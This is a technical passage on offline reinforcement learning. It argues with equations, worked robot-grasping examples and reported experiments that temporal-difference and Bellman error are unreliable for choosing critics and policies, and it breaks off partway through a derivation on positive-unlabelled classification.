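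But noise cannot be the whole explanation. Van der Laan and colleagues compared squared TD error with four other rules for choosing a critic, and measured the error in the chosen critic's estimate of a policy's return. Squared TD error came last in all four groups of tests. In the main group, on a simulated one-legged robot with varying gravity and noise, the critics it chose had an average error of 6.75, compared with 1.78 to 3.09 for the other rules. In another group, which covered 220 combinations of policy and log, the error was 73% of the range of true returns, compared with about 59 or 60% for the others. That group used standard tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, which Fujimoto and colleagues chose for their own experiments because it is deterministic. Squared TD error came last there even though predictable transitions largely remove the variance term.

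### Errors that cancel

Even the exact Bellman error, free of any variance, can be small when the values are badly wrong. Write the critic as the true Q-function plus its value error, $Q = Q^{\pi} + \Delta$, and substitute this into the definition of the Bellman error:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \Delta(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma Q^{\pi}(s',a') + \gamma \Delta(s',a')\big]$$

The true Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, so its terms drop out:

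$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

The Bellman error is the value error at the current step minus the discounted value error at the next step. If a critic is wrong in the same direction at both steps, most of the error cancels.

Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate this with two critics at a discount of 0.99. The first is too high by 1 everywhere, so its Bellman error is $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$. The second is too high or too low by 1 at random. Its Bellman error is 0.01 in size where consecutive errors share a sign and 1.99 where they differ, so the average is 1. Both critics' values are off by 1, but the first has a Bellman error a hundred times smaller. Raising its constant offset to 100 gives both critics a Bellman error of 1, although the first is now wrong by 100 and the second still by 1.

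A critic with a lower Bellman error can also have a larger value error. Suppose one critic's values are 100 too high everywhere, and another's are too high or too low by 1.99 at random. Their average absolute Bellman errors are 1 and 1.99, so choosing the lower error selects the critic whose values are about fifty times further from the true values. A proposition in the same paper shows that such a pair exists for any task and any discount factor between 0 and 1, and that the gaps can be arbitrarily large.

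The reverse relation shows where the limits lie. Rearranging the equation gives $\Delta(s,a) = \epsilon(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',a')]$, and applying it again at each later step gives

$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \epsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The value error is the discounted sum of all the Bellman errors that the policy will meet from here on. A hundredth at every step, always with the same sign, adds up to 1. If the signs alternate, the sum stays small. Writing $\bar{\epsilon}$ for the average absolute Bellman error over the states and actions that the policy visits, Fujimoto and colleagues obtain

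$$\frac{\bar{\epsilon}}{1+\gamma} \;\le\; \text{average absolute value error} \;\le\; \frac{\bar{\epsilon}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount of 0.99 and an average Bellman error of 1, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. With the grasping arm's discount of 0.9, the range narrows to about 0.53 to 10. Even then, a critic with one tenth of another's Bellman error can have the larger value error.

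Offline critics are rather likely to make errors that cancel in the temporal-difference error. When bootstrapping carries an overestimate back to earlier states, as it did with the overrated twist of the gripper, neighbouring states share a bias of the same sign. Their values are then consistent with each other even though they are all wrong.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested for this effect in a setting that ruled out other explanations. In each of five simulated robot tasks, they trained critics on a single run of an expert policy, 1,000 transitions long. The data contained every relevant state and action, and the tasks were deterministic. They compared three training methods. *Bellman residual minimisation* reduces the squared TD error directly, changing the value on both sides of the Bellman equation. FQE changes only the current value and holds the target fixed. Monte Carlo fits the critic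 to the observed returns, without using the Bellman equation. The table gives average absolute errors for two of the tasks.

| Task | Training method | Bellman error | Value error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Residual minimisation | 0.41 | 23.39 | 57 |
| | FQE | 0.76 | 8.89 | 12 |
| | Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 | 1.0 |
| Ant | Residual minimisation | 0.42 | 16.02 | 38 |
| | FQE | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
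| | Monte Carlo | 0.14 | 0.15 | 1.1 |

In the robot tasks HalfCheetah and Hopper, the Bellman error ranked the three critics in exactly the wrong order, though it ranked them correctly in Ant. The ratio of value error to Bellman error varied from 0.72 to 77 across the five tasks, most of the range that the theory allows. Plots of individual transitions showed that the Bellman error was small over long stretches where the value errors had similar size and sign.

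True values in HalfCheetah average about 1,380, so an error of 23 in this small experiment is under 2%. A critic that accurate might work well. The experiment shows that the Bellman error ranks critics unreliably even with complete data, but large value errors appear only when the data have gaps.

### Actions that the log leaves out

Zero Bellman error on the log does not guarantee accurate values, because the log rarely covers everything the policy can reach. Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate this with two states. An action leads from $s_0$ to $s_1$, and every reward is zero, so every true value is zero. The log contains the step from $s_0$ to $s_1$ but no later steps.

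Suppose the discount is 0.9 and a critic assigns 9 to the action in $s_0$ and 10 to the action in $s_1$. The TD error on the only logged transition is $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$, but the value in $s_0$ is wrong by 9. If the critic assigns 900 and 1,000 instead, the TD error is still zero, but the value in $s_0$ is wrong by 900. A critic that assigns 0 in $s_0$ and −10 in $s_1$ has the correct value for the logged action but a TD error of 9. Choosing between the last two critics by lower TD error would therefore select the one that is wrong by 900.

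This example needs only one state-action pair that the policy may reach from the log but that the log does not contain. It does not depend on noise or an unusual environment. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in every such case, infinitely many wrong critics have zero Bellman error on all the data. Recording the step from $s_0$ to $s_1$ a million more times would rule out none of them. The overrated twist of the gripper is one such missing action, so the logged movements before it can all have a TD error of zero.

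Theory can say how much coverage would be enough. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* measures it with a number $C$, the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and action and how often the log does. If the root-mean-square Bellman error on the log is $e$, then

$$|\text{estimated return} - \text{true return}| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\, e.$$

For the grasping arm, with a discount of 0.9 and an error $e$ of 0.01, the estimated return is off by at most 0.1 if the policy visits states and actions exactly as often as they appear in the log, because $C$ is then 1. If some movement is a hundred times as common under the new policy as in the log, the limit rises to 1. That is the whole range of possible returns, so the bound is uninformative. If the log omits the movement entirely, $C$ is infinite. These are worst cases. A critic may generalise well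 to movements missing from the log, but we can't tell from the TD error on the log whether it has.

Fujimoto and colleagues argue that no correction, such as adding a measure of bias, can fully repair the metric. The sum above would recover the value error exactly if it were computed on the policy's own data, but any metric computed from an incomplete log must fail in some cases. Two environments can produce the same log and differ in what follows an unlogged action. The same critic may be right in one and wrong in the other, but any metric that depends only on the log gives it the same score in both.

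### How far the errors part in practice

Constructed examples don't show how often this problem occurs in ordinary training. The main experiment in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* used the same five simulated robots. In each task, the policy under evaluation was a fully trained expert that always picks the same action in the same state. The researchers collected logs of one million transitions by running either the expert or a noisy version of it. At a noise level of 0.1, for example, the behaviour policy took a random action 10% of the time and otherwise added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the expert's action. The levels went up to 0.5, with ten training runs at each.

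Because the simulator is deterministic, the TD error equals the Bellman error and the double-sampling problem does not arise. The researchers could also compute the true Q-values by resetting the simulator to any logged state and action, letting the expert take over for 1,000 steps, and adding up the discounted rewards. They divided the average absolute error in the critic's values by the average true value, so 0.36 means that the critic was off by 36% of a typical value. In the HalfCheetah results below, the Bellman errors are mean squares.

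| Noise in the log | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Value error | FQE: Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1375.71 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 2441.75 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1219.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 244.47 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

At a noise level of 0.1, FQE's squared Bellman error was about 680 times that of residual minimisation, yet its values were nearly three times as accurate. FQE had the higher Bellman error and the lower value error in all 25 comparisons, which covered five robots at five noise levels. Anyone choosing between the two critics by Bellman error would therefore have picked the worse one every time.

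The Bellman error is just as misleading when compared down a column. As noise rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the Bellman error under residual minimisation falls by a factor of 22, while the value error grows from 0.36 to 0.50. The contrast is sharper on Humanoid, where moving from the expert's own data to a log with noise of 0.1 lowers the Bellman error from 1.11 to 0.53 but raises the value error from 0.06 to 0.69.

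Cancellation alone cannot account for the HalfCheetah value error, so part of it must come from larger Bellman errors at states and actions that the log does not cover. The mean squared Bellman error of 2.02 corresponds to a typical Bellman error of about 1.4, and the value error of 0.36 corresponds to about 500 in the task's own units. If the Bellman error were equally small everywhere the expert goes, the value error could be at most a hundred times 1.4, or about 140. For FQE, the same conversion gives a typical Bellman error of 37 and a value error of about 180, which is only about 5 times as large.

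Residual minimisation can adjust the value of the unlogged next action until it agrees with the logged one, as in the two-state example, whereas FQE holds the target fixed and moves the current value towards it. This brings the critic closer to the truth whenever the target is accurate enough, even if the two sides still differ at the end. FQE therefore depends on the network giving sensible values to unlogged actions during training, and this can fail. In HalfCheetah at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2, some FQE runs diverged and the researchers excluded them, so the table's 0.13 and 0.12 describe only the remaining runs.

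A low Bellman error may have little to do with the policy being evaluated. In a further test, the researchers used residual minimisation to evaluate a weaker policy, from an earlier stage of the expert's training. On the noisiest logs, the critic gave this policy the same value as the expert, so its estimates could not have been used to choose between the two, and the low Bellman errors would not have revealed the problem. In general, the critic's estimates were closer to the behaviour policy's true value than to that of the policy it was supposed to evaluate.

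Few offline algorithms use pure residual minimisation, so its results are an extreme case. They are still relevant to selection because picking the critic with the lowest TD error from hundreds of candidates also minimises TD error, though less thoroughly, and favours the same kinds of critic.

### When a low error does mean something

Bellman error and value error agree well in one setting. Fujimoto and colleagues took 60 critics from each training method, ten from each of the six logs, and calculated the correlation between the two errors separately for each method. They used Pearson's correlation, which has the same range as the rank correlation but accounts for the sizes of the numbers. Here a positive correlation is desirable because it means that critics with low Bellman error tend to have low value error.

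| Data used to measure the errors | Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's own | Residual minimisation | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| | FQE | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Noise of 0.1 | Residual minimisation | −0.46 | −0.83 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.65 |
| | FQE | 0.57 | 0.85 | −0.90 | −0.60 | 0.20 |

On the expert's own data the correlation is strong, except for FQE on Humanoid. This is probably because critics from the same method have similar biases, so the amount of cancellation hardly varies between them. The bound above also helps explain it, because a low enough Bellman error on the policy's own data forces the value error down. Comparisons across methods lose the benefit of similar biases. When all three methods trained on a million of the expert's own transitions, residual minimisation had the lowest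 Bellman error and typically the highest value error. The ordering was the same with a much smaller log, with ten times as much training, and when the errors were measured on the training data instead of held-out data.

With even slight noise in the behaviour policy, the correlation between Bellman error and value error becomes unpredictable. For residual minimisation it turns negative in all five tasks. For FQE it is 0.85 in Hopper and −0.90 in Walker2d, and there is no way to tell from the log which of the two a new task will resemble. The FQE figures exclude the 30% of critics with the highest Bellman errors, which the researchers removed because Pearson's correlation is sensitive to outliers. Going back to FQE's own training loss, which uses the frozen target, doesn't help either. In Walker2d at a noise level of 0.1, its correlation with value error was also −0.90.

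Offline selection almost always takes place under the unfavourable conditions, because the log comes from other policies and the candidates often come from different algorithms. It comes closest to the favourable case when all the critics come from one algorithm and evaluate a policy that stays very close to the behaviour policy. A low TD error is then some evidence that a critic is accurate, but an accurate critic can still belong to a bad policy.

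## Does an accurate value function mean a good policy?

A critic estimates a policy's return, which can be easier to estimate for a bad policy than for a good one. Suppose a successful grasp gives a reward of 100 instead of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and outcomes are predictable. Policy A never closes the gripper, so its return is always 0, and its critic predicts this exactly. Policy B has an average return of 80, and its critic overestimates the return by 5 everywhere.

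| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True return | 0 | 80 |
| Initial-state value | 0 | 85 |
| Bellman error before the last step | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bellman error at the last step | 0 | 5 |

Most of B's error cancels between one step and the next, but the last step has no next value to cancel it. Selecting by TD error picks A, which never lifts anything, while selecting by Q-value correctly picks B.

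The result depends on which next action the target uses. The errors in the table use the policy's own next action, as FQE does, and every policy, however bad, has a Q-function that satisfies this version of the Bellman equation. FQI's version uses the highest-valued next action, and only $Q^*$, the Q-function of the best possible policy, satisfies it everywhere.

Policy A's exact critic has a large error under the second version. It assigns 0 to a movement that brings the gripper around a mug, because A will not close the gripper afterwards. It assigns 100 to closing the gripper there, so the target for the movement is 0.9 × 100 = 90 and the error is −90. Zero error everywhere under this version implies an optimal policy, but when errors remain, their size is a poor guide to how good the policy is. The rest of this section uses the second version.

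### Only the order of the values matters

A *greedy* policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state, so it depends only on how the critic ranks the actions. Irpan and colleagues point out that applying any increasing function to $Q^*$ leaves the greedy policy optimal but generally makes the TD error non-zero. They think a good metric should give $Q^*$ and its transformed version the same score, so they turned to metrics based on classification.

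Take ten times the optimal values, and let $R$ be the expected reward for the action. Since $Q^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation, the discounted next value is $Q^* - R$ on average, and the Bellman error of the tenfold critic is

$$10Q^* - \big(R + 10(Q^* - R)\big) = 9R.$$

On the original grasping task, a critic whose policy is the best possible can have a Bellman error of zero at every step without a reward and 9 at a successful lift. A critic that outputs zero for every action has a Bellman error of $-R$, which is one ninth the size, so selecting by TD error would choose it even though it gives no reason to prefer one action over another.

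The argument applies to greedy policies. If an algorithm weighs Q-values against a penalty for departing from the logged data, multiplying the Q-values by ten would generally change the policy it produces.

### Small errors that add up

A critic can also estimate every value almost correctly and still rank the actions in the wrong order. Consider an undiscounted task of 100 movements, in which the arm earns a reward of 1 at the end and loses 0.05 for each clumsy movement. If it acts perfectly afterwards, a clean movement is worth 1.00 and a clumsy one 0.95. The third critic in the table is off by only 0.03 on each, but it ranks the clumsy movement higher.

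| | Optimal values | Ten times optimal | Slightly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a clean movement | 1.00 | 10.00 | 0.97 |
| Value of a clumsy movement | 0.95 | 9.50 | 0.98 |
| *Largest error relative to $Q^*$* | 0 | 9 | 0.03 |
| *Largest Bellman error* | 0 | 9 | 0.05 |
| *Return of the greedy policy* | 1 | 1 | −4 |

With the slightly wrong critic, the arm chooses the clumsy movement 100 times and loses a total of 5 in reward. Of the last two critics, the one with the far worse policy has both the lower value error and the lower Bellman error.

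The *performance difference lemma* gives the general rule for adding up such losses. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy and $V^{\pi}(s)$ for the return it can expect from state $s$. The *advantage* $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$ is the gain from taking action $a$ once and then going back to $\pi$. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for any two policies $\pi'$ and $\pi$,

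$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

It holds because we can replace $\pi$ with $\pi'$ one step at a time. Following $\pi'$ for the first step and $\pi$ from then on changes the expected return, compared with following $\pi$ throughout, by the advantage of that first step. Following $\pi'$ for a second step adds that step's discounted advantage, and so on until $\pi'$ has replaced $\pi$ completely.

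In the example, $\pi$ is the optimal policy and each clumsy movement has an advantage of −0.05, so 100 of them add up to −5. With a discount factor of 0.99, they would add up to about −3.2.

Not every error does this kind of damage. If closing the gripper is worth 0.9 and moving away is worth 0.5, the errors on the two actions must together exceed 0.4 before the greedy policy switches. If every value is within some amount of the truth, a single greedy choice can be worse than the best action by at most twice that amount, 0.06 in the example. Errors are more dangerous in tasks with many steps and many nearly equal actions.

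The example also shows that a critic's accuracy depends on which policy's value it is compared with. The third critic is within 0.03 of the optimal Q-function, but it overestimates the value of its own greedy policy by almost 5, since it predicts 0.98 and the policy earns −4.

### Which states count

The lemma averages over the states that the new policy visits, but a validation metric averages over the logged states, so each state counts in proportion to how often the behaviour policy reached it. Kakade and Langford describe a related "measure mismatch" between the states where a policy has been improved and those an optimal policy would visit.

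Suppose 95% of the logged transitions are movements towards an object and 5% are closings of the gripper. Each closing is worth 0.9, while waiting one more step is worth 0.81. One critic overvalues every approaching movement by 0.1 and is otherwise exact. It still ranks the movements correctly and closes the gripper at the right time. A second critic is exact on the approach but undervalues closing by 0.5, so its policy never closes the gripper. The mean absolute error in value over the log is 0.095 for the first critic and 0.025 for the second. Selecting the critic with the lower error would therefore give the policy that never picks anything up, even if the value error could be measured directly.

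Irpan and colleagues also average over the log in their metrics, and call relying on this "admittedly a strong assumption". They consider it reasonable when the log is broad, for example when a sufficiently random policy collected it.

*Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (Geist, Piot and Pietquin, 2016) tested how much the weighting of states matters on 100 random tasks, each with 30 states, four actions and a discount of 0.99. One method adjusted a policy to raise its average value, and the other to lower its Bellman error. Both used each policy's exact value function, computed from the known task, so neither noise nor a badly trained critic could affect the result.

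In one experiment, researchers varied how closely the weighting of states matched how often the optimal policy visits them. They measured the mismatch by the largest ratio between the two, from 1 for a perfect match up to 25. Minimising the Bellman error worked as well as raising the policy's value only when the ratio was 1. As the ratio grew, minimising the error did worse, until it no longer improved on the initial policy. The mismatch had no visible effect on the method that raised the value, even though that method consistently ended with the higher Bellman error.

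The tasks were small and artificial, and the methods trained policies instead of choosing among finished ones. Raising the true value directly is also impossible offline. But the experiment shows that the Bellman error can mislead about policies even when the value functions are perfect. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) notes that most research on minimising the Bellman error still concerns policy evaluation.

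### From Bellman error to lost return

Theory does connect the two quantities. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved in 1994 that if a critic is within $\eta$ of $Q^*$ at every state and action, its greedy policy satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_Q) \le \frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\pi_Q$ the greedy one. The 2 is the cost of one wrong choice from the previous example, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ adds up the discounted cost over an endless episode. The course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* suspect that a close relative of this bound is loose. It isn't always: the same reasoning allows a loss of 100 × 0.06 = 6 in the clumsy-movement task, and the actual loss is 5.

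Nobody can compute $\eta$ without knowing $Q^*$. Singh and Yee therefore replace it with a quantity based on the largest Bellman error $\epsilon_{\max}$, using the fact that $\eta \le \epsilon_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. This gives a loss of at most $2\epsilon_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. They refer to Williams and Baird for tighter bounds, the subject of Williams and Baird (1994), in *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions*. Going directly from Bellman error to loss removes one factor of $1-\gamma$:

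$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_Q) \le \frac{2\epsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

A result in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains where the 2 comes from in this version:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_Q) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi_Q}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \epsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \epsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The first sum covers the Bellman errors along the greedy policy's path, where positive errors make its actions look too good. The second covers the optimal policy's path, where negative errors make the right actions look too bad. Each sum is at most $\epsilon_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value. For the slightly wrong critic, the sums are 4.98 and −1.02, so the bound is again 4.98 − (−1.02) = 6. The bound depends only on errors in the states these two policies visit, and errors of opposite sign along one path can cancel.

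All these bounds require errors that are small wherever the policies go, which an average over the log does not establish. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* adds an assumption about coverage: every state-action pair makes up at least a fraction $\psi$ of the data distribution. Let $e$ be the estimated root-mean-square Bellman error on that distribution, and let $u$ be the most by which this estimate can be wrong. Then

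$$\text{root-mean-square value error} \le \frac{e+u}{\sqrt{\psi}\,(1-\gamma)}, \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_Q) \le \frac{2(e+u)}{\psi\,(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With 1,000 state-action pairs, $\psi$ is at most 0.001, and it reaches that maximum when the log covers all pairs equally. The table shows how much each bound multiplies the error.

| Bound on the lost return | Error that it multiplies | Multiplier at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Multiplier at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
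|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Yee | Largest value error | 20 | 200 |
| Singh and Yee, restated | Largest Bellman error | 200 | 20,000 |
| Direct | Largest Bellman error | 20 | 200 |
| With coverage, $\psi = 0.001$ | Root-mean-square Bellman error | 200,000 | 20,000,000 |

*Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* takes the looser bound on lost return as a sign that Bellman errors track a critic's accuracy more closely than its policy's performance. Comparing two upper bounds gives weak evidence, because a better proof might tighten either one. But the three critics for the clumsy-movement task fit the same pattern. Their Bellman errors follow their value errors closely but don't follow their returns at all.

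### When the guarantee has force

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.99, returns range from 0 to 100. The direct bound guarantees a loss of at most 1 if the Bellman error is no more than 0.005 at every state and action. The bound with coverage guarantees the same loss only if the root-mean-square error, including the uncertainty $u$, is no more than $5 \times 10^{-8}$. Above $5 \times 10^{-6}$, this bound is uninformative because it exceeds 100, the largest possible loss.

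A minimum probability for every state-action pair makes little sense for camera images, where almost no state occurs twice. The paper's appendix replaces it with a minimum density, and with a weaker condition that lets policies drift away from the logged data as long as discounting outweighs the drift. Neither condition is easy to check from a log.

A bound small enough to be useful still does not rank the candidates. If two critics have largest Bellman errors of 0.001 and 0.002, the direct bound limits their policies' losses to 0.2 and 0.4, but the second policy may lose nothing. Choosing the first critic is still safe, because its policy loses at most 0.2. If the errors are 1 and 2, the limits are 200 and 400, both beyond the scale's maximum of 100, so there is no reason to prefer either critic.

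A policy can also fail a task completely while losing little discounted return, as Singh and Yee warn. With the arm's discount set to 0.7, a lift on the twentieth step is worth $0.7^{19}$, about 0.001. If an object takes all twenty steps to lift, a policy that never lifts it would still meet a guarantee of losing at most 0.01.

In the noise experiment in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, choosing critics by lowest Bellman error gave good policies when some critics had low errors, but not when all had high errors. The researchers computed the true Bellman errors of their 30 critics, without bias from random outcomes, and called an error "high" if it exceeded that of a critic that outputs zero everywhere. Among the high-error critics, the one with the lowest error had a policy that earned 0.185, while the best policy earned 0.953. With the low-error critics included,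 the top choices by Bellman error all earned close to the optimal return. The tenfold critic, whose policy is optimal, would count as high-error by this definition.

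## What did Irpan and colleagues find when they tested these metrics?

Invented examples show that low TD error can go with a bad policy, but not how often it does. Irpan and colleagues measured this in 2019 by comparing several metrics with the true returns of many critics' greedy policies. They wanted to save robot time. In *Off-Policy Classification*, a blog post about the work, Irpan (2019) imagines a laboratory that can test ten models a day. Without a way to discard weak models using old data, the laboratory would need a hundred times as many days.

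### From a toy tree to real robot arms

The simplest task was a tree six levels deep, in which each action goes left or right and the episode ends at the bottom in success or failure. One version has a single failing endpoint, and the other has a single successful one. The researchers made 1,000 critics without any training, by drawing every Q-value at random between 0 and 1. Their log contained 1,000 episodes of random moves.

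For the video game Pong, they stopped each episode after the first point, so every episode was a win or a loss. They took 175 checkpoints from DQN and Double DQN, trained with various learning rates, discounts and batch sizes, and ran each for 3,000 episodes. The log contained 1,140 episodes played by 38 partly trained critics.

The main experiments used the grasping task from *QT-Opt*. The researchers collected two logs in simulation, one of 100,000 attempts and one of 900,000, using a hand-written script that succeeded 60% of the time, mixed with 10% random actions. Both logs used the same five objects. Training on them produced 452 and 391 checkpoints, respectively. The researchers tested every checkpoint for 700 attempts on the familiar objects and 700 on five new ones, and computed the metrics on separate logs for each set. All 843 policies came from two training runs, so the results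 are more informative about when to stop training than about which hyperparameters to use.

Irpan and colleagues compared 15 models on real robot arms, with success rates from 17% to 91%, each measured over 714 grasp attempts. Seven had trained only in simulation, and the other eight had also trained on a few thousand real grasps. The log contained 4,000 real attempts, 40% of them successful. Because the models had trained in a simulator, only the selection step was strictly offline.

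### The baselines

The first baseline was the mean squared TD error on the log, with the critic's highest-valued action as the next action.

The *discounted sum of advantages* comes from the performance difference lemma. Applied to episodes from the behaviour policy $\beta$, the lemma gives

$$J(\beta) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The behaviour policy's return is the same for every candidate, so a lower sum of advantages means a better policy. But the true advantages are unknown, so the metric uses the critic's estimates, $Q(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q(s,a')$, which are never positive. If the critic's Q-value for the logged action is 0.2 below its highest Q-value at each of five steps, the undiscounted sum is −1, and the metric estimates that the policy's return is 1 higher than the behaviour policy's. Overestimating the value of an action that isn't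 in the log lowers the sum just as a real improvement does.

The *Monte Carlo corrected error* compares a Q-value with the rewards that followed in the log, after adding back what the critic thinks the later logged actions cost:

$$\tilde{Q}(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k \big(r_{t+k} - A^{\pi}(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\big)$$

Suppose the arm moves well towards a mug but then closes its gripper too early and fails. If the critic assigns a value of 0.1 to closing early and 0.8 to the best alternative, the advantage of closing early is −0.7. With no discounting, the corrected return for the approach is the actual return of 0 minus this advantage, which is 0.7. The metric squares the difference between 0.7 and the critic's value for the approach.

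Writing each advantage out in terms of Q-values shows that the gap is a sum of TD errors:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) - \tilde{Q}(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \delta_{t+k}$$

Small TD errors of the same sign therefore add up along the episode, which should expose the shared bias that ordinary TD error misses. The value error is a similar sum of Bellman errors, but along the path the candidate policy would take instead of the logged one. Irpan and colleagues hoped that using more of the logged rewards would help, but found that it did not.

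| Task | Squared TD error | Sum of advantages | Monte Carlo corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, one failure | −0.13 | 0.07 | −0.17 |
| Tree, one success | −0.15 | 0.00 | −0.26 |
| Pong | −0.18 | −0.32 | −0.36 |
| Simulated grasping, familiar objects | −0.37 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Simulated grasping, new objects | −0.51 | 0.78 | −0.44 |
| Real grasping | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.15 |

The numbers are rank correlations with true return.

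### A correlation with the wrong sign

A good error metric should correlate negatively with return. TD error does so in the tree, Pong and simulated grasping, but mostly weakly. Its best result is in simulated grasping with new objects, where a straight line fitted to TD error explains only 10% of the variation in return ($R^2 = 0.10$).

On the real robots, the correlation between TD error and grasp success was +0.48, so models with lower TD error tended to grasp worse. With only 15 models, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.04 to 0.80, and even that assumes the models are independent, when many are variants of one another. The result is too uncertain to show that lower TD error generally goes with worse grasping on real robots, but it gives no support for choosing the model with the lowest TD error.

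The signs of these correlations are easy to misread. A conference reviewer of the paper by Irpan and colleagues was confused by the strong negative correlations of some baselines, although an error metric should correlate negatively with performance. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues, lists TD error's 0.48 on real robots beside the 0.94 of Irpan and colleagues' best metric. TD error looks moderately useful in that comparison if readers overlook that its correlation has the wrong sign.

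In their appendix, Irpan and colleagues treat correlations further from zero as better, which makes sense only if one knows the sign of the correlation in advance. Someone who learned from the simulated tests with new objects that low TD error is good, and then applied that rule to the real robot arms, would have favoured the worse models.

The sum of advantages has a similar problem. Lower values are better under its formula, so its correlations of +0.81 and +0.78 in simulated grasping should be bad results. Irpan and colleagues say the metric worked well there, which would be right if they reversed its sign before computing the correlations. If they did not, the policies whose critics estimated the most improvement tended to do worst, as overestimation would predict. The published formula and correlations are consistent with either possibility. But the correlation in Pong is −0.32, so if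 the researchers used one sign convention throughout, the metric ranked policies in the wrong direction in at least one of the two tasks. It also fitted the real-robot results poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.12, compared with 0.74 in simulation.

The Monte Carlo corrected error scored +0.33 on familiar objects and −0.44 on new ones, using the same 843 policy checkpoints.

Such reversals still occur in robotics. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) computed 67 metrics on held-out episodes for policies that controlled a robot hand. It counted a correlation as reliable only if it remained significant after correction for multiple testing and kept its sign when any one policy was left out. No metric met both criteria in groups that mixed policies using colour images with policies using 3D points, and some correlations changed sign depending on which policies were included. For 21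 checkpoints of a single type, five metrics met both criteria, all describing how smooth and direct the predicted movements were.

### What TD error did detect

TD error was a useful warning sign within a single training run. As the model with 100,000 grasps trained, its TD error on held-out grasps rose and its success rate fluctuated. Irpan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the critic was memorising its limited training data. The model with 900,000 grasps had the same TD error on training and held-out data, but a higher TD error on attempts with new objects, which it also handled less well.

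Both comparisons hold the algorithm and the discount fixed, so they avoid many of the differences that make TD errors incomparable between runs. They rely on plotted curves from one run each. Still, they support using held-out TD error to check whether a critic has overfitted, even if it cannot show which of two well-fitted critics has the better policy.

### Treating actions as right or wrong

Since a greedy policy depends only on the order of the Q-values, Irpan and colleagues proposed judging a critic by how well it separates good actions from bad ones. They considered tasks without discounting whose only reward comes at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. An action is *feasible* if the best possible policy would still have some chance of success after it, and *catastrophic* if success has become impossible. For example, moving the gripper slightly off course is feasible because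 the arm can correct it, but knocking the last object out of reach is catastrophic. These labels depend on the task, so they are the same for every candidate policy.

A policy can fail because it chooses a catastrophic action or because bad luck follows a feasible one. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance, averaged over the $T$ steps, that the policy makes its first catastrophic choice at that step, given that success was still possible. Let $c$ be the largest chance that luck alone turns a feasible action into a hopeless state. At each step the chance of failing for the first time is at most the sum of the two kinds of risk, and adding up the steps gives

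$$R(\pi) \ge 1 - T(\epsilon + c),$$

where $R(\pi)$ is the policy's success rate. With 20 steps, an error rate of 0.01 and no bad luck, the policy succeeds at least 80% of the time. If $c$ is 0.02, the guarantee drops to 40%, and if $c$ is 0.05 it drops below zero. The bound is therefore most useful when outcomes are nearly predictable, and Irpan lists predictable outcomes as one of the method's two assumptions.

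The log does not label actions as feasible or catastrophic. Every action in a successful attempt must have been feasible, but a failed attempt may contain nineteen sensible movements and one fatal one. Learning from *positive and unlabelled* examples deals with this by subtraction. Let $p$ be the share of feasible actions, and suppose the critic approves of an action when its Q-value exceeds a threshold $b$. The approved actions are a mixture of feasible and catastrophic ones, so

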